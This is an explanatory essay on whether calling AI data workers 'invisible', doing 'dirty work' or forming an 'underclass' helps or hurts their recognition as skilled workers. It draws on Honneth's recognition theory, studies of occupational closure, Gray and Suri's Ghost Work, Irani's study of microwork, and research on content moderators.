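# How "invisible", "dirty work" and "underclass" labels affect the recognition of AI data workers

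## Data workers, recognition and professional status

Data workers are paid to produce, label, check or moderate the data on which AI systems and online platforms depend. They usually work through an intermediary rather than for the technology company that uses the result, and many live in low-wage countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. Scholars, journalists and campaigners have called them invisible. Some have called what they do "dirty work", the sociologist Everett Hughes's term for tasks that people regard as degrading and pass to others. Some have called the workers an underclass, or a lumpenproletariat, Marx's disparaging name for the poor outside regular wage labour. Some researchers and worker organisations now think that such labels make it harder to win acceptance for data work as a skilled occupation.

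### What data workers do

Names for data workers are used inconsistently. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists "annotators", "labellers", "raters", "crowdworkers", "microworkers" and several more, and treats them as largely interchangeable. Data annotation is the general term for attaching labels, ratings or corrections to data so that developers can train or test a model on it. Content moderation means reviewing what users post and deciding whether it may stay online.

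In image labelling, a worker follows a set of instructions to find every object of the listed kinds in a photograph, draw a rectangle (a "bounding box") or a closer outline around each, and assign it a category. The worker then submits the image for checking. The software in a self-driving car learns to tell pedestrians from cyclists by training on a great many such images. The work is harder when the instructions don't cover a case. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* gives the example of a shirt that appears in a mirror, where the worker has to decide whether the reflection counts as an item of clothing. The material can also be grim. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP (2025) that labellers have to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them.

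Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of unlabelled text, then on examples that people have labelled, and then through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this third stage, a worker reads a prompt and several possible chatbot answers, compares the answers against guidelines, and ranks them. The developers use those rankings to train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Some workers also rewrite answers, such as the "AI tutors" in a Pulitzer Center report who correct errors and shape responses. One of them, a South African, begins the day by logging on to a chat service and hoping for tasks. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a freelance journalist named Osborne describes checking AI-generated video clips for Meta for blur, surreal errors and inappropriate content. He felt that he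 was "not using journalism skills at all", which leaves open whether the job needs other skills.

Content moderators review posts that users have reported or software has flagged. They work out which of the platform's rules each post might break, then leave it up or take it down. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), including five co-authors from the African Content Moderators Union, stress how often the guidelines don't cover a post. Moderators in Africa also have to use guidelines that companies designed for English-speaking countries and that ignore local politics and languages. Platforms train automatic filters on moderators' decisions, so moderation is also a form of data annotation.

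### Outsourcing firms and microwork platforms

Many technology companies buy this labour from business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, the kind that also run call centres. These firms hire the workers, often on short contracts and usually to work in an office, and assign human managers to supervise them. Pidoux and colleagues describe one manager who had to hold a team to 50 tasks a day. One such firm, Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, has supplied moderators to Facebook and labellers to OpenAI. Workers have a contract with the outsourcing firm, not the client, and confidentiality clauses stop them from talking about the arrangement. Some people who moderate and annotate are officially employed as "customer service representatives", so even their job title may not show what they do.

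Microwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are websites that pay people for each small task and treat them as independent contractors. Software does most of what a manager would do. New workers accept a user agreement, often take an unpaid course that ends with a test, and then watch a queue for tasks. In accounts collected by Privacy International, an algorithm controls which tasks each worker can claim, a timer runs while the worker labels, and unfinished tasks return to the pool for someone else. One annotator in Kenya got into the habit of waking every few hours at night to check for jobs. Former employees of Scale AI, the parent company of the labelling platform Remotasks, said pay on the platform varied with the number of available annotators and how quickly the client needed the work.

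Platform workers tend to be even further from the client. Kenyans on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, or that Scale's clients included OpenAI and Meta, and their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, has so far interviewed only ten workers, in China and Australia, but their accounts are similar. The platforms class them as "users", they often cannot find out which company they are labelling for, and they do not know whether a person or an AI agent assesses their work. Distance from the client also affects the work itself. Smart and colleagues point out that annotators seldom have a way to question the categories in their instructions, and that whoever pays for a project decides what its labels mean.

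### Honneth's theory of recognition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, recognising a person in the philosophical sense involves a positive judgment about some feature of theirs, and often an obligation to treat them accordingly. This differs from identifying a thing as what it is, which we can do without approving of it.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth (1995), in *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition*, developed the version of this idea that researchers now apply to data workers. He starts from the claim that people come to value themselves only through other people's attitudes to them, and he distinguishes three kinds of recognition, each with its own form of injury. Love, which for him includes friendship and parental care, gives people the basic confidence to voice their needs. Abuse and rape damage that confidence. Legal respect means having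 the same rights as everyone else. It supports self-respect, which is injured when people are excluded or denied rights.

Honneth uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Joel Feinberg to show why kindness cannot replace rights. Feinberg imagined a society called Nowheresville, where people treat one another well but nobody has any rights. Its members may have everything they need, but they lack the standing to claim any of it as a right. A moderator whose employer offers counselling as a favour, and can withdraw it, is in much the same position.

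Social esteem, unlike respect, is given for what sets a person apart. People earn it for abilities and achievements that others see as contributing to shared goals, and it supports self-esteem, the sense of having something of value to offer. Denigration and insult damage it. In *Translator's Introduction to Axel Honneth, The Struggle for Recognition*, Joel Anderson (1996) gives the example of homemakers, who have little from which to draw a sense of accomplishment, however well they do their work, if their society considers homemaking an insignificant contribution.

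In Honneth's view, no modern society has a neutral scale for the worth of different abilities, so groups compete to have their own accomplishments valued. A movement that draws public attention to neglected abilities has a better chance of raising its members' standing. Honneth also links esteem to pay, describing it as "indirectly coupled" with the way a society distributes income. In later work he made the link more direct, arguing that because capitalist societies profess to reward achievement, workers can appeal to that principle when they demand better pay. They can also call it an injustice when a job loses status merely because more women do it.

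None of this proves that esteem raises wages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics reply that markets pay for output that buyers want, whatever skill went into it. A client might admire its annotators in Nairobi and still move the work to a cheaper city. The philosopher Nancy Fraser objects more broadly that much economic injustice comes from how capitalism works, not from a failure of recognition.

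### Four meanings of recognition

"Recognition" of data workers can mean several things, each of which workers can gain or lose separately. The loosest meaning is public awareness. Time magazine reported to a very large audience in a 2023 investigation that Kenyans had earned less than two dollars an hour classifying disturbing content for ChatGPT. By the philosophers' test, this awareness is only identification, since a reader can know about the workers without valuing their abilities.

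Data workers find it harder to gain esteem for their skill. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* compares its writer, who trains models in Silicon Valley, with a friend who has the same education and could easily do the same job. The writer's work is considered prestigious, while the friend labels data as a side gig that he cannot list on his CV.

Legal employment status is a matter of whether the law treats someone as an employee, with the protections that go with it. It comes apart from esteem in both directions. A moderator at an outsourcing firm may have an employment contract and get no credit for good judgment. Meanwhile Yang reports that labellers with doctorates or similar qualifications in rich countries can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour for specialised tasks, in a trade where the platforms do not count workers as employees. (Such tasks are rare. Most of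 the people Yang interviewed do general labelling, which normally brings in A$6 a day or less.)

A union needs recognition too, from the state that registers it and from the employers who have to bargain with it. Pidoux and colleagues use the word in two senses when they write about the African Content Moderators Union. The union is "now recognised for speaking out publicly", but it has been unable to register formally, which also cuts it off from independent funding. Kanyugi's organisation, the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, had about 800 members in October 2025 and was preparing a code of conduct for the big labelling platforms, which would bind only those that agreed to it.

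### Professional status and occupational closure

An occupation has professional status when it is accepted as skilled work with its own standards, career steps, and pay and protection to match. Sociologists do not think that difficult work automatically gains this status. In *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick define an occupation as a community of people with similar skills who carry out common and fairly lasting tasks. In their account, it becomes a profession once its members have convinced others, especially the state and the public, to recognize it as one. Members of a profession, rather than clients or employers, largely decide what their work consists of, how to do it, and whether someone has done it well.

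The main instrument is occupational closure, or control over who may practise. Saks and Adams describe how occupations use the state to restrict entry to a limited group of eligible people, which raises the market value of those inside. A licence is the strictest form because it makes it illegal for anyone else to do the task. A diploma that employers require is a looser form, though it also gives them evidence of what the holder can do. Unions mostly press employers for a larger share instead of keeping competitors out.

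Occupational closure seems to raise wages, though the gains may be smaller in low-paying occupations. Bol and Weeden (2013), in *Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom*, found that closure raised average occupational wages in both countries, with particularly strong effects for vocational credentials and unions. According to *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality*, the pay advantage of licensed workers in the United States grew significantly between 1983 and 2019 in high-paying occupations, but not in lower-paying ones.

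Most data workers have very little of this. Kenya, like many other countries, has no law on annotation work, let alone a licence for it. Platforms write their own entry tests, and other companies don't have to accept a pass. If workers in one country limited their numbers, the client could go elsewhere; one Kenyan annotator told reporters that tasks were becoming scarce as the work moved to places such as Nepal and the Philippines. The client defines the labels, an unknown assessor judges the result, and workers have hardly any right of appeal. The tasks are also not "fairly lasting" for everyone. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whose essay Longreads featured, worked on seven AI-training projects on four platforms between February and April 2026 and lost her place on every one.

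Doctors who label medical data and lawyers who label legal answers are better placed, but the entry restrictions (closure) that protect them apply to medicine and law, not to labelling. Similar restrictions on labelling could exclude some of the people Yang spoke to, who had turned to it because they could not find other employment, for reasons that included disability, pregnancy and having only just graduated.

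Data work can be difficult even though no licence or diploma is required to do it. Smart and colleagues note that people see annotation as unskilled, although accurate annotation is slow and expensive to produce. Because data workers have no licence or diploma to certify their skills, they depend heavily on what the public, employers and legislators believe about their abilities. Descriptions of data workers in the press and in scholarship influence those beliefs. Pidoux and colleagues accept that the familiar labels may capture part of the workers' situation, but think they can undermine the struggle for recognition.

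Honneth's theory partly supports this worry. A group raises its standing when the public notices its abilities, and a label about suffering or exclusion directs attention elsewhere. But a demand for legal rights rests on equal standing, not skill, so the same label, even if accurate, might help workers in court or in parliament while hurting them with employers. It is also uncertain how much they would gain by getting rid of it, since Anderson reads Honneth as holding that removing a demeaning image only gives people the chance to earn esteem.

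## The case for calling data work invisible

The case for calling data work "invisible" starts with companies that earn more when nobody notices the people who do the work. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes workers in Madagascar who are the "algorithm" behind supposedly AI-powered cameras, watching the footage for anomalies in day and night shifts. Customers who think software is watching have no reason to ask about working hours, and labour inspectors have no reason to visit. Williams and Miceli say that start-ups usually disguise people as AI because venture capitalists press them to have the technology. If a business depends on hiding its workers, any effort to improve their conditions has to begin by drawing attention to them.

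It is unclear how often companies pass off human work as AI. Williams and Miceli cite a London investment firm's study that found no evidence of AI in 40 percent of 2,830 European start-ups described as "AI-focused". They take this as a sign of widespread hidden labour, but some of these companies may just be selling ordinary software. The study shows that AI use is often exaggerated, but it doesn't establish what share of these companies rely on hidden workers.

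### Housework, domestic service and nursing

Scholars were calling work invisible long before anyone labelled data for chatbots. According to *Mechanisms of invisibility* (2017), a review of the research, Arlene Kaplan Daniels coined the phrase "invisible work" in the mid-1980s for women's unpaid housework and volunteering. In *Invisible Work* (1987), she observed that people ordinarily reserve the word "work" for what they must do for pay. They also believe that everyone should contribute to society by working, so a person whose efforts don't count as work seems to contribute nothing. Kaplan Daniels wanted to widen the concept because she thought greater awareness of such labour would dignify it and bring respect to those who do it. Anyone who calls a group of workers invisible in order to help them relies on some version of this causal claim.

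Data workers are paid, however little, so what they do counts as work by the everyday test. *Mechanisms of invisibility* gives a broader account of invisible work that can include them, in which cultural, legal and spatial mechanisms each obscure the fact that someone is working and so help to lower the work's economic value. All three plausibly affect data workers, because many people regard annotation as unskilled, platforms do not class annotators as employees, and the work happens in bedrooms and offices far from the product's users. The article also criticises scholars for applying "invisible" to many types of labour with little agreement on what it means.

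Star and Strauss (1999), two sociologists writing for designers of workplace software, give the most careful account of what "invisible" means. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* begins with the claim that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible". People decide whether someone is working by looking at indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished product, and the indicators change with the setting. In one example, outsiders ask the nuns of a convent to pray for the sick, and there is always a waiting list. A bedridden nun can still pray for people on the list, so the convent values her as a worker, while elsewhere people might see her as an old woman with nothing to do.

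Star and Strauss then distinguish two situations that the word "invisible" tends to conflate. In domestic service, the work is visible but the worker is not. The sociologist Judith Rollins, who took jobs as a maid for her research, found that employers supervised cleaning in minute detail but held private conversations in front of her as though the room were empty. One employer turned the heating down when leaving for the day, although a domestic worker was still in the house. Nurses have the opposite problem. Everyone in a hospital sees them but takes much of their work for granted as "care", and hospitals routinely threw away nursing records once patients had gone home. A group in Iowa responded by classifying everything nurses do, with research references for each item, in a project that involved more than 300 people.

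Sometimes both the worker and the work are invisible. Star and Strauss mention managers who allocate resources by productivity figures without seeing the workplace, and shoppers who buy goods made far away. An annotator on a microwork platform is hidden in much the same way. A content moderator in an outsourcing firm's office is more like the nurse, because the manager can see the moderator at a desk but may not see the judgment it takes to decide whether a post in Swahili is a threat or a joke.

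The maid needs other people to treat her as present, while the nurse needs somebody to describe her skill in enough detail that a hospital will record it and pay for it. A newspaper article revealing that moderators exist could help with the maid's problem but would do nothing about the nurse's, which is the one that affects professional status.

Naming unseen work has sometimes helped it gain recognition. Star and Strauss report that after a campaign in Canada, the May 1996 census asked about unpaid work for the first time, including bathing children and caring for the elderly. This recognition was modest, since it brought no wage, but the state had begun to count the work.

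### Ghost work

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri gave the idea its best-known form for the digital economy. Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, use the term for the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems, which they say is "often intentionally hidden". (The book's subtitle, with its "new global underclass", makes a separate claim about class.)

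They trace the hiding to the application programming interface (API), a fixed list of the instructions that a program will accept from other programs. Normally a computer carries out those instructions, but Amazon Mechanical Turk lets developers send tasks to people in the same way. A developer can write a few lines of code that post a task, collect a person's answer and pay for it, much as if the code were calling other software. The developer never has to meet, interview or write to the person who answers.

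Gray and Suri illustrate this with an imagined but realistic scene. Sam, an Uber driver in Chicago, shaves off his beard. Uber's software compares his morning selfie with the photo on file, finds a mismatch and flags his account just as a passenger, Emily, requests a ride. The two photos go to the platform CrowdFlower, where Ayesha, at her kitchen table in Hyderabad, claims the task. A timer runs while she compares the eyes and the dimples. She clicks "okay", which clears Sam's account, and Emily gets into the car. Gray and Suri estimate that one in every hundred Uber pickups in the United States involves such a check, or about 13,000 a day.

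Emily can see Sam, the driver, but Ayesha can see only two small pictures of him, and neither he nor Emily knows that Ayesha exists. Her invisibility has practical consequences for both Sam and Ayesha. If she had clicked the other button, Sam could have lost his income. He would probably have blamed the software, and he could not have appealed to Ayesha. If the person who checks her answer rejects it, she isn't paid and has no real way to complain.

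The book also describes individual workers. Joan, in Houston, labels pictures that users have flagged as offensive, and with years of practice she makes about $40 in a ten-hour day. Justin, who looks after two small sons, had to label images of "camelback couches" without knowing what one was, and spent what he called an enormous amount of time looking up the terms. He was paid by the task.

Gray and Suri call on-demand work "neither inherently good nor bad", and argue that it becomes ghost work when nobody defines it and consumers cannot see it. No employment law properly fits people who depend on a platform but not on any single employer. Gray and Suri also expect the need for this work to continue. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations quotes Gray on what the book calls the "paradox of automation's last mile", in which each technical advance creates new tasks that need human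 insight. If that is right, waiting for machines to take over the hidden jobs will not solve the problem, because new hidden jobs will replace them.

One difficulty is that the term can be applied too broadly. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell notes that Gray and Suri at times include all sorts of platform workers, although the central idea is about the unseen person who supplies judgment inside an AI system. An Uber driver has many of Ayesha's problems with pay and legal status. But passengers can see the driver, so his problems must have a cause other than being hidden, and some of Ayesha's may too.

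### Who gains from hiding the workers

*The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) goes further into the motives. Lilly Irani spent four years around the crowdsourcing business as both participant and observer, attending its conferences, interviewing executives, and helping to run a website for Mechanical Turk workers. She examines what the arrangement does for clients besides getting their tasks done.

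Amazon built Mechanical Turk because many of its product pages were duplicates and its engineers had found detecting them with AI "insurmountable". The website let people anywhere check pages for a small payment, and Amazon then opened it to other companies. Jeff Bezos introduced it in 2006 as "human-as-a-service". A client sees only a string of letters and numbers identifying the worker, the time the task took, and the answer. The client can refuse to pay without giving a reason. One large client, Dahn Tamir, told Irani that reading a worker's email costs more than the worker's pay, so the whole process has to be automated.

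Some clients are small firms that commission work from as many as 60,000 people. They manage these workers through code and spreadsheets, which lets them keep thinking of themselves as programmers rather than managers. Irani argues that this self-image benefits them financially. At an industry panel, the head of a crowdsourcing start-up asked whether the company was a labour business or a software business. An investor replied that software companies get higher valuations, and that he had hoped he was investing in "a technology company and not a labor company".

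Keeping data work out of sight also helps high-technology companies present their workplaces as creative and free of hierarchy, an image that tedious work spoils. Irani retells a story from a blogger, Stig Hammond, whose company's email-sorting program broke. Hammond gave the job to Wamique, a promising member of the support staff, and felt bad about it, but joined in when colleagues nicknamed Wamique "the Human API". With Mechanical Turk, a manager can send the same chore to somebody outside the office and avoid feeling bad in front of a colleague. This leaves the "innovators" in the office and gives outside workers what one admirer of crowdsourcing called "dull, brainless" tasks. Irani points to a precedent in the 1940s, when women programmed the first electronic computers for male scientists. Historians then largely left these women out of the story of invention.

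If Irani is right, engineers' reputation for innovation rests partly on other people's work going uncredited. A bit of publicity would then not be enough to correct the low esteem of data workers, because engineers' esteem partly depends on it. Irani gives one example of how a company may react to attempts to publicize such work. Google fired an employee who tried to interview and document Scan Ops, a separate group of workers it employed to scan books. Irani thinks more was at stake than a security breach, since the existence of Scan Ops contradicted Google's image as a congenial place to work.

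Still, Irani shows only that companies benefit from hiding workers, not that they hide them for that purpose. The investor's remark is one exchange at one panel. Programmers also hide things out of habit, because they learn to use a piece of code without looking at how it works inside, whether or not a person is doing the work. Sharon Chiarella, an Amazon vice-president, told Irani that showing clients so little about workers sped up hiring and prevented discrimination by race or gender. That is a legitimate argument for invisibility, and workers might agree with it, but invisibility protects them only as long as clients don't look for other signs of who they are. At one meetup, young engineers who wanted to keep out Indian workers joked that they would block anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket.

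### The risk of surveillance

Star and Strauss, whose work supporters of the term often cite, did not think visibility was always good for workers. In a passage quoted in *Making Information Infrastructure Work (In)visible As University Campuses Reopen* (Snider, 2020), they write that it can bring legitimacy and "rescue from obscurity", but also "opportunities for surveillance". The nurses, for example, had to record their work to get credit for it, which meant more paperwork and gave administrators a new way to check up on them. They wanted the hospital to know that a nurse had sat with a dying patient, but not to specify what she should say.

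Snider found a similar tension among maintenance staff at an American university during the pandemic. A technician named Carl kept careful notes of a network repair so that he could justify being on a closed campus. His superiors saw that such notes could help them ask for more money, because much of the maintenance came under "other duties as assigned" and the people who set budgets didn't know about it. But the notes also showed where Carl had been and what he had done there. Snider's early findings, from about 51 hours of observation and 13 interviews, show that such a record could be used to control workers, but include no case in which one harmed a worker.

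Defenders of the term can answer that data workers are already under surveillance. Timers, acceptance rates and hidden test questions track annotators throughout the day without making them visible to users or regulators. Other workers have also been watched closely without getting credit for their work. One couple in Rollins's research put a tape recorder in their domestic worker's bedroom. Williams and Miceli describe Amazon delivery drivers who can be penalised if cameras in their vans record them yawning. The drivers' data helps train the system that monitors them, but neither their job descriptions nor their consent forms describe them as training AI.

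So the danger is in showing more of the work to the people who already control it. Copying the nurses by documenting every judgment an annotator makes might appeal to data workers, but this reform carries the greatest danger. Such a record could prove to a client that the job takes skill, but the client could also use it to set tighter quotas or to train software to do the checking instead.

### Invisible to whom?

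Raval (2021), in *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World*, accepts that "invisible work" has been an important concept for thinking about the value of work and workers' well-being. But Raval, who has studied platform workers in South Asia, asks how the work is invisible, and for whom. *Tech Labor*, Avle and Fox's introduction to the forum in which the essay appeared, reports that Raval also asks whose interests the talk of invisibility serves. Casilli (2025) summarises this line of criticism in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*. Critics object that the traditional concept takes a Western point of view for granted, assumes a "public" that cannot see the work, and makes a complicated history of unequal power look natural.

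Gray and Suri's own interviews show what she means. Kala, who has a degree in electrical engineering, works from her bedroom in Bangalore on a platform that Microsoft built. When she has to decide whether a phrase is offensive, she calls in her two teenage sons, because they know more English slang. Her work is visible to her family but not to someone using a search engine in Seattle. A writer who calls Kala invisible without qualification treats the Seattle user's view as the normal one.

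Calling data workers invisible can flatter the journalist or academic who reveals them, and who gets credit for discovering people whose neighbours have known about them for years. Companies can also make use of workers' visibility. At crowdsourcing conferences, Irani saw cardboard cutouts of smiling workers from poorer countries, and she saw similar pictures on the website of the outsourcing firm Samasource (now Sama). The workers in the pictures were very visible, but somebody else had chosen their poses.

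A defender can reply that the concept is still useful if writers say who the work is invisible to, such as users or the labour ministry. Star and Strauss had said in 1999 that invisibility depends on context. On this view, Raval's question improves the concept without replacing it. The reply is less useful to a campaigner who has room for only one adjective.

### What comes after visibility

Williams and Miceli use the language of invisibility throughout their essay but conclude that visibility is "certainly not enough". By September 2023 the press had covered data work a good deal, reporting that American contractors on ChatGPT received $15 an hour, while Kenyans who did similar tasks for the same client received less than $2. This exposure forced the people who commission such work to justify the low pay. They said that $2 was fair pay in Kenya and that paying more would disrupt the local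 economy.

Williams and Miceli therefore argue that pay should depend on the nature of the work and the value it creates instead of the country where it happens. They also say that governments should enforce international labour standards, and that workers need ways to raise complaints and a part in the decisions that affect them. They name two organisations already working on such solutions, Fairwork and Turkopticon. Turkopticon runs a browser tool that lets Mechanical Turk workers review their employers.

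Defenders of the label can accept all of this, since they only called naming a first step. Nobody can enforce a standard in a workplace they have never heard of. But the later steps need other arguments. A minimum wage in Nairobi depends on what Kenyan law requires and who enforces it, and a client will pay annotators for expertise only if it believes they have some. Calling the work invisible doesn't supply either argument, and at most gets people to listen.

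Williams and Miceli also count ordinary users as hidden AI workers, because they do unpaid labour when they train image-recognition systems by solving "not a robot" puzzles or help improve ChatGPT by giving an answer a thumbs down. The point is reasonable, and they want users to have the right to refuse and to seek compensation. But grouping annotators with all users may not help annotators, because someone who spends forty hours a week applying a long set of guidelines looks less like a specialist if every user is an AI worker.

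### Casilli's "inconspicuous production"

The sociologist Antonio Casilli accepts the observation behind the term "invisible work" but would replace the term with "inconspicuous production". Thorstein Veblen had coined "conspicuous consumption" for spending that shows off a person's status. In 1970 the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman reversed the phrase to describe the unglamorous but necessary part of any job that customers never see. A lawyer who appears before a judge, for example, also spends hours putting papers in files, and Casilli calls the filing inconspicuous production. He argues that every occupation mixes conspicuous and inconspicuous tasks. "Invisible work", by contrast, refers to whole occupations that people undervalue.

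This has some advantages for data workers. It puts the annotator on the same scale as the lawyer and directs attention to particular hours that someone could count and bill for. Crowdworkers train for tasks, chase payments and look things up, as Justin did in his unpaid research into sofas. A demand that platforms pay for such time is much more specific than a demand that the public see the workers.

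Casilli also uses the idea to criticise forecasts of automation. A 2013 study by Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. According to Casilli, such studies divide each job into tasks and estimate how many a computer could perform. He objects that researchers can only list the tasks they notice. In his view, machines take over the conspicuous tasks in a job while people go on doing the rest with less credit. He also suggests that complete automation may be unattainable because AI will always need fresh human data. This is the weakest part of his argument, because his example of a question that is hard for a machine, how many feet fit in a shoe, comes from a 2020 article about GPT-3, and AI has improved enormously since then. His distinction between conspicuous and inconspicuous tasks doesn't depend on whether complete automation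 is possible.

Supporters of "invisible" can reasonably reply that the comparison with lawyers is too favorable to the industry. A lawyer who spends the morning filing goes to court in the afternoon, and gets the fee and the reputation for the whole day. An annotator's job may have no such visible part, and when every part of a job is out of sight, it is accurate to call the job invisible. "Invisible" also implies that somebody hid the work, while "inconspicuous" suggests that it just happened to escape notice. Casilli rejects that idea and says that platforms use hidden production to create an illusion of automation, but readers who see only the term "inconspicuous" won't know this.

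### A labeller under a confidentiality agreement

Whether data work is invisible depends heavily on the audience. In an invented case, a woman in Nairobi labels violent images for an American company's chatbot through an outsourcing firm. She has signed an agreement not to name the client or describe her tasks to anyone outside the firm.

| Who might see her | What they see now | What seeing more could change |
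|---|---|---|
| Family | That she goes to work and comes home upset | They could understand and comfort her, and be proud of what she does. Her pay would stay the same. |
| Manager | Attendance, speed and error rate | Credit for good judgment in hard cases, or tighter quotas |
| Client | Finished labels, a price and a delivery date | She could question bad instructions, and the client could no longer plead ignorance of her conditions. It might also move the contract. |
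| User | A chatbot that refuses to produce gore | Public sympathy, and perhaps pressure on the client |
| Regulator | A registered company with a payroll | Inspection of her hours, pay and psychological care, under whatever law already covers her |

A data worker is already very visible to her manager. Her nondisclosure agreement mostly hides her from people who might take her side. Those people could each do something different for her, so anyone campaigning to "make her visible" has to specify to whom.

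Most writing about invisible workers is aimed at users, who can do the least for a data worker directly. A regulator could do more without any publicity. Clients have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as unreleased products or pictures of private people, but a rule that let workers speak freely to labour inspectors, doctors and union officials would still protect those secrets. It would also avoid the risk that worried Star and Strauss, because it would give managers nothing new to measure.

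A data worker's next employer cannot see her work either. If her agreement forbids her to say what she labelled, for whom or to what standard, three years of difficult judgments appear on her CV only as a line about customer service. This may be the most damaging clause in the agreement for a worker who wants others to treat her occupation as skilled.

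## The case for calling data work dirty work

Writers who call data work dirty work suggest that few people look for it because most would rather not see it. The label "invisible" doesn't explain this. They take the term from Everett Hughes, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, who used it both for tasks that workers feel are beneath them and for wrongs that respectable people leave others to commit. Writers on data work often don't distinguish between these two meanings.

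### What Hughes meant

In "Work and the Self" (1951), Hughes wrote that people face the same essential problems at work whether they are in a famous laboratory or a pickle factory. One of these problems is that every occupation includes some dirty work. In *The Social Drama of Daily Work* (2024), a guide to Hughes's ideas for historians, Schneewind stresses that outsiders can't guess which tasks the workers will resent. The sociologist Raymond Gold interviewed 37 Chicago janitors in 1949 and 1950. They hated garbage. But they were proud of running their own day, and they were just as bitter about repairs when tenants demanded them at all hours, even though repairs were cleaner and took more skill.

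People usually hand such tasks to someone lower down if they can. Surgeons handle blood without losing standing, and Hughes thought they had made this task part of a prestigious role. But Schneewind points out that a surgeon would be deeply offended to have to mop the same blood off the floor, so an orderly does it. The people who take over rejected tasks may in time become a separate occupation, whose members have their own pride and their own dirty work to pass on.

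Hughes explained much of an occupation's standing by its "licence" and "mandate". A licence is permission to do for pay what other people may not do, such as cutting someone open. A mandate is a successful claim to set the terms of the work. In *Licence and Mandate*, Hughes observed that a mandate can be modest, when workers merely get others to give them some room. Doctors have gone much further and control the working conditions of nurses and technicians. With enough authority of this kind, an occupation can make a disgusting task honourable. Dirt alone doesn't determine an occupation's standing. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper about what robots are for, gives the example of funeral directors and butchers in the United States. Both handle death, but funeral directors have relatively high prestige and butchers relatively low.

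"Good People and Dirty Work" (1962) deals with a much worse case, the Nazi atrocities. According to McBain's *How our lives depend on dirty work* (2021), a German architect told Hughes, who was teaching in Frankfurt in 1948, how ashamed he was of the atrocities, then added that there had been a Jewish "problem" that somebody had to settle. Hughes came to think that upstanding people may tacitly support harm that they would never do themselves. He saw prison guards as a milder case, since the public can leave prisoners to them and still believe in its own goodness. The journalist Eyal Press has since applied the idea to the contemporary United States. Press (2021) accepts that harsh judgments of people whose jobs involve violence may be right, but argues that everyone else is implicated too.

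The comparison with content moderation is only partly fair. The Germans Hughes described left it to others to do harm, whereas moderators mostly remove the evidence of harm that someone else has done. In both cases, though, the public wants the result and avoids learning how it is achieved. Facebook's users want a feed without beheadings, but few ask who watches the videos to remove them.

### Three kinds of taint and three defences

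The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner turned Hughes's observations into a classification of three kinds of taint. Their paper *Contextualizing Dirty Work* defines physical taint as the stigma of contact with things like garbage, death or danger. Social taint comes from stigmatized clients or a servile relationship, and moral taint comes from work that people consider sinful, confrontational or deceptive. The categories cover occupations as different as dentistry and exotic dancing.

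Content moderation can be physically, socially and morally tainted. Moderators see death and injury, though only on a screen. They deal all day with abusive users and take orders from a client through an outsourcing firm. Some users will also regard them as censors, and they may have to approve material that seems plainly wrong. According to *Dirty Work and Dirtier Work*, people tend to see physically and socially tainted work as "more necessary than evil" and morally tainted work as more evil than necessary. If so, moderators will find it easier to justify looking at disturbing material than to justify what they left online.

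Research had suggested that people in dirty jobs often think well of themselves, even though stigma ought to damage their self-esteem. In *How can you do it?* (1999), Ashforth and Kreiner explain this by arguing that stigma drives workers together into a strong occupational culture, which helps them change, in three ways, what the dirt means to them.

Reframing gives the job a different meaning. One moderator told the information scholar Sarah T. Roberts that without moderation the internet would be "a cesspool", which presents contact with filth as protection for everyone else. Recalibrating changes the standard by which people judge the job. A hypothetical moderator who removed nine hundred posts and alerted the police to one child in danger might judge the shift by the alert rather than the removals. Refocusing moves attention to a part of the job that carries no stigma. Max Breen, a moderator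 Roberts interviewed, hated one of his company's policies but said of his superiors that "they always listened to me". That may be refocusing, or his superiors may simply have treated him well.

All three are easier with colleagues. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a review of ways to protect people who work with harmful content, cites research in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, though it is unclear which caused which, because severe distress may make people withdraw. A moderator in an office has people nearby who have seen the same things. An annotator on a microwork platform may never meet another annotator, and so faces the stigma without the culture that Ashforth and Kreiner think protects people from it.

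### Roberts's moderators

Roberts did more than anyone to attach the phrase "dirty work" to content moderation. *Commercial Content Moderation: Digital Laborers' Dirty Work* (Roberts, 2016) doesn't cite Hughes but describes much of what interested him. Moderators almost always work in secret, for low pay and with relatively low status, reviewing material that may be pornographic, violent or disgusting. Their employers consider them good at the job if they leave no trace and can stomach the content without complaint.

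Roberts's interviews also show who had authority at MegaTech, her name for a large Silicon Valley company. A policy team of four or five people ranked above the moderators and made the rules. Moderators met with the team every week and could send it videos that no rule covered. Breen, a 24-year-old moderator, argued against a rule that blackface did not count as hate speech by default, and had "probably ten meltdowns" over it. The policy team listened to him but never changed the rule, so in Hughes's terms he had no mandate.

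Breen complained to Roberts about having to leave racist videos online, though a visitor to MegaTech would probably have assumed that gore was the dirty part of his job. In *How America Learned to Outsource Its Dirtiest Work to the Least Powerful*, an interview in The Nation about his book on dirty work, Press calls this kind of harm "moral injury", meaning that somebody's professional duties go so far against their values that they feel they have betrayed themselves. Counselling designed for people who have seen too much violence might do little for this injury, and a change in the blackface rule would probably have helped Breen more.

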